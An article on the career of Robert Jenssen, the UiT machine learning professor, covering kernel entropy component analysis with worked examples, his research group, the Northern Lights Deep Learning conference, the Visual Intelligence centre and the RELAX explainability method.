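# Robert Jenssen: career of the UiT machine learning professor who directs Visual Intelligence

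## Doctoral research in Tromsø and Florida

Robert Jenssen is a professor of machine learning at UiT The Arctic University of Norway in Tromsø and directs Visual Intelligence, a research centre for deep learning on images. According to his UiT staff profile, *Robert Jenssen*, he is also an adjunct professor at the Pioneer Centre for AI in Copenhagen and at the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute in Oslo.

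Machine learning means building computer programs that take their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A neural network is one such program, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by links with adjustable weights. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. A network turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers called its representation. The method Jenssen published in 2010 does not use a neural network, but it has the related aim of producing a short list of numbers that keeps what matters in the data.

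The dates in the timeline come from two employers' pages: his UiT profile and the Norwegian Computing Center's undated notice of his appointment in Oslo, *New research scientist has joined NR*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002/2003 | Guest researcher in Jose Principe's laboratory, University of Florida |
| 2003 | Honourable mention, best paper award of the journal *Pattern Recognition* |
| March–April 2004 | Second stay in Florida |
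| 2005 | Outstanding Student Paper Award at ICASSP, a signal processing conference |
| 2007 | Young Investigator Award, University of Tromsø |
| 2008/2009 | Guest researcher with Klaus-Robert Müller, Technical University of Berlin |
| 2010 | Article on kernel entropy component analysis |
| 2012/2013 | Guest professor with Lars Kai Hansen, Technical University of Denmark |
| 2013 | Letters prize of the IEEE Geoscience and Remote Sensing Society |
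| 2025 | Research and Development Award, UiT |
| 2026 | Fellow of the International Association for Pattern Recognition |

### The laboratory in Gainesville

Jenssen trained in the physics department of the University of Tromsø, now UiT. His UiT profile does not give the title or date of his doctoral thesis, so his papers from those years are the best guide to his doctoral work. Torbjørn Eltoft, of the same department, co-authored several of them. The 2005 award was for student papers, which suggests that both Florida stays fell during or close to his doctoral years.

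Principe's Computational NeuroEngineering Laboratory worked on information theoretic learning, which trains and analyses learning systems using measures of entropy and divergence estimated from the data. The usual alternative is to minimise an average squared error, which captures only part of the information in a data set. In *Learning from Examples with Information Theoretic Criteria*, Principe, Xu and colleagues trained systems directly from samples by raising or lowering the entropy of the systems' output. They compared the calculation to physics, with every data point acting on every other, and called the resulting sum an information potential. By the time of his plenary lecture *Data Modeling using Kernels and Information Theoretic Learning* (2007), Principe was treating kernel methods as a main theme alongside information theoretic learning. In the lecture he thanked Deniz Erdogmus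 and Ken Hild, two of Jenssen's co-authors.

The joint papers are mostly about how those two themes fit together. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two data points are, and kernel methods were then a large, separate field with its own geometric justification. In *The Laplacian PDF Distance* (2004), Jenssen, Erdogmus, Principe and Eltoft introduced a distance between probability densities and showed that, in the geometry of kernel methods, it measures the angle between the averages of two clusters. The same four followed it with a journal article, *Some Equivalences between Kernel Methods and Information Theoretic Methods* (2006). Another article from that year, *The Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence and Parzen Windowing*, drew connections to graph theory as well.

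A more practical paper came out of a 2005 workshop in St. Augustine, Florida. Jenssen, Erdogmus and Hild sorted data into clusters by moving points between groups until the groups' densities were as far apart as possible. To reduce computation, they estimated each step from a small sample of M points instead of all N, so the work grows as M times N. They reported good results on several irregularly shaped data sets. The collaboration continued after the doctorate, and Jenssen co-wrote the chapter *A reproducing kernel Hilbert space framework for Information-Theoretic Learning* in Principe's 2010 textbook (Principe, Xu and colleagues, 2010).

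### From entropy to a table of similarities

The entropy in all this work is Rényi's quadratic entropy. For a probability density p(x) it is

H = −log ∫ p(x)² dx.

The integral is large and the entropy low when the density is concentrated in a few places, and the entropy rises as the probability spreads out.

With real data, p is unknown and must be estimated from N points. Parzen windowing, a standard method, puts a small bump on each point and takes the average of the bumps as the density. Squaring that average and integrating gives a sum with one term for every pair of points, the overlap of their two bumps. If the bumps are Gaussian, the overlap is also a Gaussian function of the distance between the points, which makes it a kernel. The overlaps for all pairs form an N-by-N table K, the kernel matrix, and the entropy estimate is −log of its mean entry, or −log(1ᵀK1/N²), where 1 is a vector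 of ones.

For example, three equally spaced points on a line could have a Gaussian kernel value of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.0625 between the two ends, since doubling the distance raises the kernel value to the fourth power. Each point has a kernel value of 1 with itself. The nine values add up to 5.125 and their mean is 0.569. The entropy estimate is the negative natural logarithm of that mean, 0.563, up to an additive constant that depends on how the kernel is scaled.

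Comparing two densities p and q takes the same ingredients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ∫pq can never exceed √(∫p² ∫q²), and the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence measures how far short it falls:

D = −log [ ∫pq / √(∫p² ∫q²) ].

It is zero when the densities are equal and grows without limit as their overlap disappears. The credit for it belongs to Principe's side of the collaboration, as Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Conditional Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence with Applications to Time-Series Data*, state in a paper that both Jenssen and Principe signed; they date it to 2000. (They also square the ratio inside the logarithm, so their values are twice those given here.)

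If the left and middle points form one group and the right point forms the other, the mean score across the groups is 0.281. The mean score within the pair is 0.75, and the single point scores 1 with itself, so the ratio is 0.325 and the divergence is 1.12. A suitable kernel acts as an inner product between the points after they are mapped into a larger "feature space". The ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two groups' averages in that space, which here is about 71 degrees.

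### Kernel entropy component analysis

Jenssen's own method starts from the same table of scores and selects a few directions in feature space to keep. *Kernel Maximum Entropy Data Transformation and an Enhanced Spectral Clustering Algorithm*, by Jenssen, Eltoft and colleagues, presented its forerunner, kernel MaxEnt, about three years before the journal article.

Any kernel matrix of the usual kind splits into eigenvectors e, each with an eigenvalue λ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and √λ times its entries gives the coordinates of the data points along that direction. The established technique, kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA), keeps the directions with the largest λ, because those preserve the most variance in feature space. Jenssen and his co-authors looked at the entropy instead. The sum of all entries of K, which fixes the entropy estimate, splits up in the same way:

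1ᵀK1 = Σ λ(eᵀ1)².

So each direction makes a contribution of its own to the estimate, and kernel entropy component analysis keeps the directions with the largest contributions. Two things decide the size of a contribution, the eigenvalue and the sum of the eigenvector's entries. For the three points the numbers are these:

| What the direction separates | Eigenvalue λ | Entropy contribution λ(eᵀ1)² |
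|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all entries have the same sign | 1.739 | 5.104 |
| Left end from right end | 0.938 | 0 |
| Middle from both ends | 0.323 | 0.021 |

Both rankings keep the top row when reducing to two dimensions. Ranking by eigenvalue then adds the left–right direction, while ranking by entropy adds the middle–ends direction because the left–right entries (+0.707, 0 and −0.707) sum to zero.

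In this example, the entropy ranking preserves the full sum of 5.125, while the eigenvalue ranking loses 0.021 of it, less than half a per cent. But the entropy ranking also gives the left and right points identical coordinates, although they were originally the furthest apart. The same cancellation would occur with two slightly overlapping groups that are exact mirror images, because the entries of every direction that distinguishes them sum to zero. The method preserves an entropy estimate, but whether this also preserves the groups depends on the data.

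On less symmetrical data, kernel MaxEnt often selects different components from kernel PCA, and this was the argument for using it. The kernel MaxEnt paper gives an example with three concentric rings of 63, 126 and 126 points. The first, fourth and seventh eigenvalues contributed most to the entropy. Their eigenvectors had a block structure that matched the rings, and in the new coordinates each ring lay along its own line from the origin, nearly at right angles to the other two. Kernel PCA, which kept the first three eigenvalues, did not separate the rings by angle in this way.

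That suggested a clustering algorithm. It transforms the data, chooses starting averages for the clusters, assigns each point to the cluster whose average makes the smallest angle with it, updates the averages and repeats. Jenssen and colleagues tested it on three data sets over a range of kernel widths, comparing it with the same algorithm using kernel PCA and with a leading method by Ng, Jordan and Weiss. On a two-cluster set it matched the Ng method throughout and beat kernel PCA at small widths. On the rings it was best over most of the range, and on a benchmark of thyroid data it was considerably better than both other methods over a wide range. They called the experiments preliminary.

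The full article, *Kernel Entropy Component Analysis* (2010), appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading journal in the field. It gave the method the name it still has and applied it to clustering and to removing noise from patterns. In *Spectral Clustering and Kernel Methods* (2017), his lecture slides for a winter school, Jenssen applied the method to photographs of faces. It selected the first, fourth and tenth directions, and the clusters corresponded to smiling, open eyes and shadowed eyes.

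### Use by others, and weak points

Most of the evidence so far comes from Jenssen and his co-authors, but some comes from outside. *A survey of dimensionality reduction techniques* (2014) gives the method a section and treats it as an information-theoretic generalisation of principal component analysis, on the ground that variance is a limited measure of information. This shows that other researchers recognised the method, but the section does not test it.

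Jenssen reproduces slides that Sagem, a French aerospace and defence company, presented at a flight-safety conference in January 2013. Sagem had used kernel entropy component analysis to build a detector for unusual flights, and tested it on 721 approaches from Porto to Orly by Transavia France, with 14 measurements per flight. The detector flagged 35 flights, including one in which the conventional analysis had found no event. The pilot of that flight had descended early to avoid a thundercloud. Sagem also reported better results than with a standard competitor, the one-class support vector machine, but the slides include no figures for that comparison.

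The weaknesses are well documented, largely by Jenssen and people who worked with him. *Optimized Kernel Entropy Components* (Izquierdo-Verdiguier, Laparra and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote with researchers in Valencia, points out that the directions are only as good as the density estimate behind them. That estimate depends on the width of the bumps, and no way of choosing the width without labelled data is generally accepted. In a master's thesis that Jenssen supervised, Vikjord (2012) made the same criticism of information theoretic methods in general and added that they have trouble with data that vary on different scales.

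The method can also need many directions to capture the available information potential. Izquierdo-Verdiguier and colleagues found that it needed five or more on three small artificial data sets, with 80, 20 and 45 training points. They then rotated the directions, which packed nearly all of the potential into one. The rotation adds computation to a method that already requires a lot. Splitting the kernel matrix into eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points, so doubling the data means eight times the work. Kernel PCA can use only the leading eigenvectors, but the entropy ranking in theory requires all of them, because an eigenvector far down the list may make a large contribution.

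### The early awards

Only some of the early prizes can be matched to particular papers. The Norwegian Computing Center names the honoured papers for 2010 and 2013, but not for the 2003 *Pattern Recognition* mention or the 2005 ICASSP student award, and the UiT profile lists none of the papers. The 2007 prize, which the University of Tromsø awards every two years, went to Jenssen as a young investigator, not for a particular paper.

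The journal made the kernel entropy article the featured paper of its May 2010 issue. The 2013 prize went to *Kernel Entropy Component Analysis for Remote Sensing Image Clustering* (2012), which Jenssen wrote with Luis Gómez-Chova and Gustau Camps-Valls of Valencia. They used the angle-based clustering to separate cloud from clear ground in satellite images. The letter had already been the editor's choice in the March 2012 issue. Of the five honours, this prize is the best evidence that the method was useful to other people, because it came from a society of remote sensing specialists and not from Jenssen's own university or from machine learning.

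### The ideas return, 2024 to 2026

Jenssen's recent publications again use terms from his Florida years, now alongside neural networks. His UiT profile lists a 2024 conference paper that applies the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence to regression, and a special issue on information theoretic methods that he edited in 2025. The most direct continuation of the Florida work is a paper on the conditional Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, published in a journal in 2025.

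The original divergence compares two distributions of some quantity y, while the conditional version compares two rules for getting from an input x to y, such as the true relation between a house's features and its price and the relation a network has learned. Yu and colleagues showed how to estimate the conditional version, like the original, from sums of kernel scores, weighting the scores between outputs according to how similar the inputs are. This avoids the matrix inversion that makes the computation for a rival measure, conditional maximum mean discrepancy, grow with the cube of the sample size. Networks trained with the conditional divergence did slightly better than those trained with squared error on two tasks, predicting house prices in California and estimating the rotation of handwritten digits. Users still have to choose the kernel width.

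*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a NeurIPS paper from his group, is an attempt to avoid that choice. It uses neither Rényi entropy nor kernels, but it addresses the same question as the early work, namely how much information the data carry about the right answer at a given point in the system. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on its input if that input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Each input to the network therefore switches on a certain set of units, and all inputs that switch on the same set form a region in which the network is a simple linear function. These regions already divide the data into bins, so one can measure how well the bins predict the class without setting a width.

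Across 75 small networks, the count agreed closely with three established estimators, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.92. It fails when the bins are so fine that almost every data point has its own region, because the estimate then rises to its maximum whatever the network has learned. Merging regions that apply nearly the same linear function helps in networks of moderate width, but the user must then choose a tolerance, so the method again depends on a setting. A high value can also be misleading. In a control experiment, a network with three layers of 25 units, trained on randomly shuffled labels, classified only 15.9 per cent of test points correctly but still scored 2.433 bits out of a possible 2.639. Convolutional networks, a standard type for images, are left for future work because nearly every data point in them occupies its own region.

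## Building the UiT Machine Learning Group

The UiT Machine Learning Group belongs to the Department of Physics and Technology, where Jenssen trained. Physics research in Tromsø grew out of early twentieth-century work on the northern lights, and UiT now lists machine learning among the department's research groups, alongside space physics and Earth observation. The department has more than 120 employees, including 35 permanent researchers, but UiT gives no separate figure for the machine learning group.

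The group's own pages and the employers' accounts of Jenssen also omit the founding date. The Norwegian Computing Center described him as director of a "Machine Learning @ UiT Lab" in an undated notice, which must be from 2013 or later because it mentions a prize from that year. The group had several funded projects and was running its own workshop by 2018, but it could be much older. Jenssen was supervising master's students on information theoretic methods by 2012, and his papers with Torbjørn Eltoft of the same department go back to 2004. He is the earliest recorded head, though none of these accounts calls him the founder.

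A much bigger claim about the group's age appears in the headline "Norges eldste KI-miljø" ("Norway's oldest AI community"), which Visual Intelligence's *News archive* lists under 18 March 2025 as an item from the business newspaper Dagens Næringsliv. The item was almost certainly part of a supplement, not the newspaper's own reporting. The file name of the picture beside it contains "bilag", Norwegian for "supplement". The Norwegian Computing Center's record of the piece, *Norges eldste fagmiljø innen KI* (2025), dates it to 9 March and links to a publication called "Forskning for fremtiden" (Research for the Future) on the account of a company named Markedsmedia. Neither listing shows who paid for the piece, gives a starting year for the group or compares it with other Norwegian universities. Jenssen's work from the early 2000s makes Tromsø a fairly early home for machine learning in Norway,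 but it cannot show that Tromsø came first, and there is no good reason to repeat the headline as fact.

### Partners abroad and money at home

After Florida, Jenssen spent time abroad with Klaus-Robert Müller's machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin in 2008/2009 and Lars Kai Hansen's Cognitive Systems Section at the Technical University of Denmark in 2012/2013. Hansen later served as an opponent, or outside examiner, when Kristoffer Wickstrøm defended his doctorate, according to the UiT Machine Learning Group. Kristoffer Olesen, also from the Technical University of Denmark, joined the group for a research stay, and Teresa Dorszewski, a doctoral student in the Cognitive Systems Section, visited from January to April 2025.

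Wickstrøm has visited another laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin, as well as Gustau Camps-Valls in Valencia. Camps-Valls shared the 2013 remote sensing prize with Jenssen. Whether Jenssen arranged any of these visits is not on record, but they closely match his earlier contacts.

The group's early Norwegian funding came from two Research Council of Norway schemes: FRIPRO, which pays for basic research that scientists propose themselves, and IKTPLUSS, which covers information technology. The Norwegian Computing Center lists both as partial funders of the group but gives no amounts. Jenssen was also a senior researcher at the Norwegian Center on Integrated Care and Telemedicine, part of the University Hospital of North Norway, and a part-time professor at the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo. The computing center and the Tromsø group agreed to build expertise in deep learning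 together.

Later funding included a Facebook research grant to develop detectors for fake news and faulty arguments, according to the UiT Machine Learning Group's *Publicity* page. The postdoctoral researcher Jonas Nordhaug Myhre was to do this work with colleagues in Cambridge and Bergen. Santander Consumer Bank took part in a doctoral project on credit scoring. Michael Kampffmeyer, one of Jenssen's former doctoral students, won a FRIPRO grant of his own for explainable image analysis. Other funding went to two projects on decision support that doctors could understand, and to an AI product to improve positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer through the body.

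### From kernels to deep networks

In April 2013 Jenssen was still speaking on the subject that had made his name. His London seminar, listed by UCL ELLIS as *Entropy-Relevant Dimensions in Kernel Feature Space* (2013), was about choosing directions in a kernel's feature space. A later, undated talk in Bergen shows him moving from kernel methods to deep learning. According to the University of Bergen's *Information theoretic kernel machines for spectral clustering and deep learning research*, he started with kernel entropy component analysis and went on to recent work that trained deep networks without labels, using a divergence as the training target and kernels to constrain the training. By November 2017 he was explaining deep learning to a Tromsø workshop on clinical text. A visiting textbook author called the talk "very pedagogical" in the blog post *Norwegian Center for E-health Research,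 Tromsø, 22 Nov 2017*.

The hospital papers also moved from kernel methods to neural networks. Early ones used kernels to predict complications of bowel surgery. In 2017 Karl Øyvind Mikalsen, Jenssen and two colleagues published a kernel for comparing patients whose series of measurements have gaps. A year later Andreas Storvik Strauman, Mikalsen, Jenssen and others used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, to identify infections after surgery from blood tests with missing values.

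Deep learning usually needs large amounts of data labelled by experts, and its decisions are hard to explain. Both problems matter a great deal in hospitals. Sigma2, Norway's provider of supercomputing for research, describes the group's computing project as an effort to develop new algorithms in light of these problems. Much of the group's later work deals with either learning from few labels or explaining what a network has learned.

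Jenssen also coordinated the machine learning and statistics teaching in UiT's master's programme in applied physics and mathematics, and headed the department's electrical engineering section. His faculty gave him its Outstanding Lecturer Award in 2018. A study programme in artificial intelligence was later planned to start in autumn 2021, with the group playing a key role in teaching it. It is not clear who designed the programme, so the credit belongs to the group rather than to Jenssen alone. The group is also responsible for several of the department's courses, and companies propose projects to master's students at yearly "pitch days".

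### Finding delirium in patient records

The hospital partnership's best-known result is a 2017 paper by Mikalsen, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, *Using anchors from free text in electronic health records to diagnose postoperative delirium*. The researchers tried to detect delirium from what staff had written in patients' records. This state of confusion is common among elderly patients after major surgery and often goes undiagnosed.

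The data came from QUAKE, a quality project in the hospital's gastrosurgical department, under the clinic head Rolv-Ole Lindsetmo. *Kunstig intelligens i helsetjenesten* (Jenssen, 2019), a set of slides for a conference on health data security, describes records from 2004 to 2012 that included diagnosis codes, blood tests, radiology reports and the notes of nurses and doctors. The records stayed encrypted in a secure zone at the hospital, where only approved staff could access them. To make the text usable for a learning program, the researchers turned it into counts, such as how often "drowsy" or "disoriented" occurred in a patient's notes. Once they added age, sex and test results, a list of more than 20,000 numbers represented each patient.

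A program of this kind normally learns from patients whose diagnosis is already known. This is a problem for delirium because many cases are never diagnosed, and paying clinicians to review old records is slow and expensive. Mikalsen and colleagues used an existing approach called learning with anchors. An anchor is an observation that indicates a condition strongly enough to stand in for the missing diagnosis. The program treats records containing an anchor as examples of the condition, learns what else they have in common, and can then look for the same pattern in records without the anchor.

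A poorly chosen anchor teaches the program to recognise the wrong thing. Earlier users had relied on clinicians to suggest anchors. The 2017 paper added a step that sorts the free text into clusters and plots it, to help find good candidates in the data.

The program's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.96, compared with 0.51 for the baseline methods. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and recall is the share of patients with the condition whom the program flags. An area near 1 means that the program flags nearly all the patients who have the condition and few who don't. The figure comes from one hospital, and the measure depends on how common the condition is among the patients in the test, so another hospital could not expect the same number.

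Press coverage also described the result slightly differently from the paper. In June 2019 the Norwegian Center for E-health Research published an item about computers in Tromsø that could identify patients at risk. The paper is about detecting delirium, not predicting who will get it. Detection is useful because staff miss delirium.

In 2018 the International Medical Informatics Association picked the paper as one of the four best of 2017 on decision support. Its editors chose 15 candidates from 57 papers, and outside reviewers then read those 15. According to Jenssen's slides, the selection began with over 1,000 papers. The award is good outside evidence of the research's quality, though on its news page the group calls it the award for "best article" in the field and doesn't mention the other three winners. Mikalsen was first of the ten authors and Jenssen last, the usual place for a senior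 researcher. Jenssen also supervised Mikalsen's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Unsupervised and Weakly Supervised Learning with Emphasis on Data-Driven Healthcare*, completed in 2019.

In papers from 2018, Mikalsen and colleagues extended the approach to patients with several diseases at once, and Mads Adrian Hansen led an attempt to combine anchors with deep learning. Mikalsen's more recent publications show no sign that the delirium detector is in routine use. He is now an associate professor of clinical medicine and heads the hospital's centre for patient-near artificial intelligence, according to UiT's *Karl Øyvind Mikalsen*. There he tests new AI tools to judge whether the health service can use them, and works on language models that remove identifying details from patient records. In October 2025, he and colleagues reported on a decision aid for spine surgery that is built into the record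 system, and described it as an early-stage innovation.

### The Northern Lights conference

Jenssen was general chair of the Scandinavian Conference on Image Analysis in 2017. A student he supervised won its best student paper award, but because he chaired the conference, the award is weaker independent recognition than one from elsewhere. In 2018 the group started its own workshop on deep learning methods, which no Scandinavian meeting covered at the time. The group already had fairly large projects with industry and the public sector, so "we felt it should be us," he told Computer Vision News in *Deep Learning Conference* (2023). Between 30 and 40 people attended.

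The second workshop was still small. The organisers planned for 40 participants and direct costs of 190,000 kroner, according to the Research Council of Norway's *Northern Lights Deep Learning (NLDL) Workshop, Tromsø 9-10 January 2019*. Travel and hotels for five invited speakers accounted for 80,000 kroner. One of the group's FRIPRO grants included 100,000 kroner for a workshop, and the organisers applied to IKTPLUSS for the remaining 90,000. UiT also contributed 20 hours of Jenssen's time. He was general chair again, with Kampffmeyer and Arnt-Børre Salberg of the Norwegian Computing Center as co-chairs. Participants who wanted to present needed only a one-page abstract.

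The workshop became more formal from 2020, when UiT's library published the first *Proceedings of the Northern Lights Deep Learning Workshop 2020* (2020). The 2021 edition was online and free. By 2023 it was a full conference, and the organisers had to close registration for lack of space. Jenssen told Computer Vision News that 250 to 300 people had taken the cable car up a mountain one evening to look for the northern lights, and he acknowledged that the lights are part of the attraction. UiT's *250 researchers at the world's northernmost conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar size for January 2025, so attendance seems to have levelled off after the early growth.

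The 2025 programme included a five-day winter school and sessions for industry, with the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium as main partner. By then Jenssen shared the organising work with several colleagues. He and Kampffmeyer were joint general chairs in 2023, and younger researchers such as Stine Hansen and Srishti Gautam helped organise that year's conference. Kampffmeyer spoke for the 2025 conference as one of its main organisers. Wickstrøm now shares responsibility for the scientific programme.

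### Students and successors

Kampffmeyer is the student who most clearly took over part of Jenssen's job. Jenssen supervised his thesis, *Advancing Segmentation and Unsupervised Learning Within the Field of Deep Learning*, which dealt with satellite and medical images and with learning from unlabelled data. By February 2023 Kampffmeyer headed the group, while Jenssen directed Visual Intelligence, the research centre that the group had won funding to lead. Kampffmeyer became a professor at 32 and received UiT's prize for young researchers in 2025. He has also followed Jenssen into a part-time professorship at the Norwegian Computing Center. His publication list, in UiT's *Michael Kampffmeyer*, includes many papers written without Jenssen, on subjects from video search to woodpecker damage on power-line poles.

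Wickstrøm wrote his thesis on deep learning for health care and stayed on. He is now an associate professor in the group and a principal investigator at Visual Intelligence, working mainly on explaining neural networks and on learning from few labels. Rogelio Andrade Mancisidor, who did the credit scoring project with Santander, left for an assistant professorship at BI, a Norwegian business school, before defending his thesis. He still works with his former colleagues, and in 2025 he published a paper with Jenssen, Kampffmeyer and Shujian Yu at a leading machine learning conference. Daniel Trosten, whom Jenssen co-supervised, won the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Society's dissertation award in 2023.

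UiT and the group chose to publicise these careers, so they may not be typical. Still, several of the people Jenssen trained have stayed in Tromsø and kept working together. In January 2026, he, Kampffmeyer, Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and two others published a paper on outlining the liver, its blood vessels and tumours in CT scans when the training images are only partly labelled.

Recruitment continues, increasingly through larger organisations around the group. Visual Intelligence advertised four doctoral positions in Tromsø in May 2025. UiT's notice *Up to 5 PhD Fellows in Machine Learning at the Arctic Institute*, with a June 2026 deadline, offered posts at the university's newer AI initiative.

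The group is also a partner in Integreat, a Centre of Excellence for knowledge-driven machine learning led by the University of Oslo. The Research Council funds Centres of Excellence to do basic research, and this one runs for ten years. In UiT's project *Transforming ocean surveying by the power of DL and statistical methods*, for example, researchers plan to do the more theoretical parts of one work package in close collaboration with Integreat. The group's announcement presents the partnership as a collective achievement and doesn't give Jenssen a particular role.

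## Directing the Visual Intelligence centre

In 2020 the UiT Machine Learning Group won funding to head a Centre for Research-based Innovation (SFI, from the Norwegian name). Jenssen has directed the centre, Visual Intelligence, since its first year.

### How an SFI works

The Research Council of Norway funds SFIs so that companies and research groups will work together over many years. NTNU's *Norwegian Centre for Research-based Innovation SFI* also lists technology transfer and researcher training among their purposes. The research is supposed to start from industry's long-term needs, according to the council's *Departementsvise årsrapporter 2025*.

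The host applies together with user partners, the companies and public bodies that expect to use the research. The most recent round opened in August 2024 and had two application phases. The Research Council of Norway's *Centre for Research-based Innovation* (2024) provided templates for the user partners' letters of intent and funding plan. Visual Intelligence came from the previous round, and the details may have been different then.

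The Research Council and the partners share the cost. The council's *Norges forskningsråds årsrapport 2025* gives a total of 768 million kroner for eight new centres, or 96 million each on average. These figures indicate the size of the scheme, not Visual Intelligence's own budget. User partners also bring data and practical problems. In return they get research on those problems, contact with specialists and a chance to recruit the doctoral students.

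A panel of international experts reviews each centre about halfway through its term. In an earlier round, a centre that failed the review would have closed after five years instead of eight, according to Kooperation International's *Midterm evaluation of the Centres for Research-based Innovation*. The panel doesn't make that decision, and in one earlier evaluation the Research Council of Norway asked the experts to advise the centres on improvements and not to comment on whether each should continue.

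### Who runs Visual Intelligence

The centre opened officially on 14 January 2021, and its first doctoral students started that month. UiT hosts the centre, with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Computing Center as research partners. The user partners come from health care, fisheries research, the oil industry and satellite services. Funding runs until 2028.

Visual Intelligence's *Annual Report 2021* lists 11 board members, eight of them from user partners, the organisations meant to benefit from the research. The user partners therefore had a majority over the three organisations that led the research. Anita Schumacher, chief executive of the University Hospital of North Norway, chaired the board.

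Jenssen headed the management team, with Anne Solberg of the University of Oslo and Line Eikvil of the Norwegian Computing Center as co-directors and Inger Solheim as administrative coordinator. The centre also had a team of principal investigators, a group of innovation coordinators and an advisory committee with members from universities in Finland, Germany, Britain and Denmark. The organisation chart doesn't show which decisions Jenssen can take alone. But he answers to a board and shares management with a co-director at each of the other research institutions, so the centre's results can't be credited to him alone.

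The arrangement has been stable. Jenssen, Eikvil, Solberg and Solheim all co-wrote the centre's annual report for 2025, published in April 2026. The partners have changed a little more. The current list in *Visual Intelligence*, from Norsk Regnesentral (the Norwegian Computing Center), omits Terratec, a company that had a seat on the 2021 board, and includes the oil company Aker BP, which had none.

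### Four kinds of image, four shared problems

The centre works on medicine and health, marine science, energy, and Earth observation. The main argument for putting these fields in one centre is that the people who analyse their images run into similar difficulties, even with images as different as a mammogram and a sonar recording of a shoal of fish.

The first difficulty, as in the group's hospital work, is a shortage of labelled data. Suaiba Amina Salahuddin, one of the first doctoral students, worked on getting a network to outline structures in medical images from only a few labelled samples, even when it had not seen those structures in training. In the energy area, the Norwegian Computing Center is working with Equinor and Aker BP on a foundation model for seismic data, which geologists use to map underground rock layers. A foundation model first learns general patterns from a large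 amount of data, so later tasks need fewer labels. This one was trained on the supercomputer Olivia using Diskos, Norway's national store of exploration and production data.

The centre also wants networks to estimate their confidence, use information from outside the image, and give some explanation of their output. Kongsberg Satellite Services (KSAT), which monitors the sea for ships and oil spills, had faced several of these problems before it joined. It set up a machine learning team in 2018 and tested whether a program could find oil in radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites. Guðmundur Jökulsson of KSAT wrote in the 2021 report that the results were promising, but the company still didn't know how good its training data were when it combined several radar instruments, or how far it could trust the answers. It had experts on the sensors but no capacity for research on the learning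 methods.

Oil damps the ripples on the water, so a spill appears as a dark patch in a radar image. Calm water can also look dark, which is one reason the weather matters. KSAT and the Norwegian Computing Center are now exploring foundation models for detecting spills and giving them the wind speed and direction. The Norwegian Computing Center reports that the wind data improve the model's performance, but does not say by how much or how many spills the model misses.

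Two separate lines of work address breast cancer. The Norwegian Computing Center, working with the Cancer Registry of Norway, has built a network that detects and highlights tumours in mammograms. In Tromsø, Solveig Thrun, Salahuddin, Wickstrøm and others are trying to predict a woman's risk of cancer from mammograms taken at different times and from different angles. Predicting risk is harder than detecting tumours because the images may not contain a tumour yet. UiT The Arctic University of Norway lists several contributions on risk prediction from 2026, including a benchmark for comparing models.

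### Explaining a representation with RELAX

*RELAX: Representation Learning Explainability*, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2023, deals with explaining networks that learn without labels, as many now do, and produce only a representation of the image. Most explanation methods start from a network's final answer, such as "tumour", and look for the pixels that led to it, but these networks give no such answer.

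The method hides random parts of the image, runs the rest through the network and compares the resulting representation with that of the full image. If the two are similar, the visible pixels must contain most of the information the network uses. After repeating this with many random masks, it scores each pixel by how similar the representations were when that pixel was visible.

Let mₙᵢ be 1 if mask n leaves pixel i visible and 0 if it hides it. Let sₙ be the similarity between the representation of the whole image and that of the image under mask n, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The importance of pixel i is then

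Rᵢ = Σₙ sₙmₙᵢ / Σₙ mₙᵢ,

and its uncertainty is the spread of the same similarities around that average:

Uᵢ = Σₙ (sₙ − Rᵢ)²mₙᵢ / Σₙ mₙᵢ.

If every pixel is visible equally often, instead dividing the first sum by the number of masks changes the scale of the importance scores but not their order.

An image with four pixels, A, B, C and D, has six masks that leave two visible. Suppose the similarities are 0.9 for A and B, 0.8 for A and C, 0.7 for A and D, 0.4 for B and C, 0.3 for B and D, and 0.2 for C and D.

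| Pixel | Similarities when visible | Importance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.069 |
| C | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.062 |
| D | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.047 |

Pixel A comes out as important whatever else is visible, so its uncertainty is low. B gets its high value only when A is also visible, and without A its similarities are 0.4 and 0.3. Even D, the least useful pixel, scores 0.40, because it shares one of its masks with A. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking pixels than as absolute amounts.

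The uncertainty in RELAX describes how much the similarity varies from mask to mask, but a user would usually rather know whether a pixel is definitely important. *REPEAT*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, addresses this by running a random method such as RELAX several times. Each run classes a pixel as important or unimportant, and the share of runs in which it is important gives a score and a degree of certainty. A pixel classed as important in nine runs out of ten is probably important, while the result for one classed as important in five is uncertain. In one test, REPEAT's certainty values were more useful than earlier methods for identifying images unlike those the network had trained on.

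The other problem is speed, since every mask requires another pass through the network. *Finding NEM-U* (ICML 2024) trains a second network to produce the mask directly, so a new image doesn't need a long series of random trials. In tests, NEM-U was faster than the leading alternatives and produced simpler masks, which still picked out the relevant part of the image with high accuracy. The follow-up, *NEMt* (2025), was for medical images. It can explain a particular output, such as one disease among several, which a map of the whole representation can't do.

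These maps don't show why a pixel matters or whether the network should use it. If a network has learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a good map will highlight the label, but someone still has to notice that using it is a mistake. Partly hidden images may also look unlike anything in the network's training data, so some of the change in the representation may come from the hiding itself.

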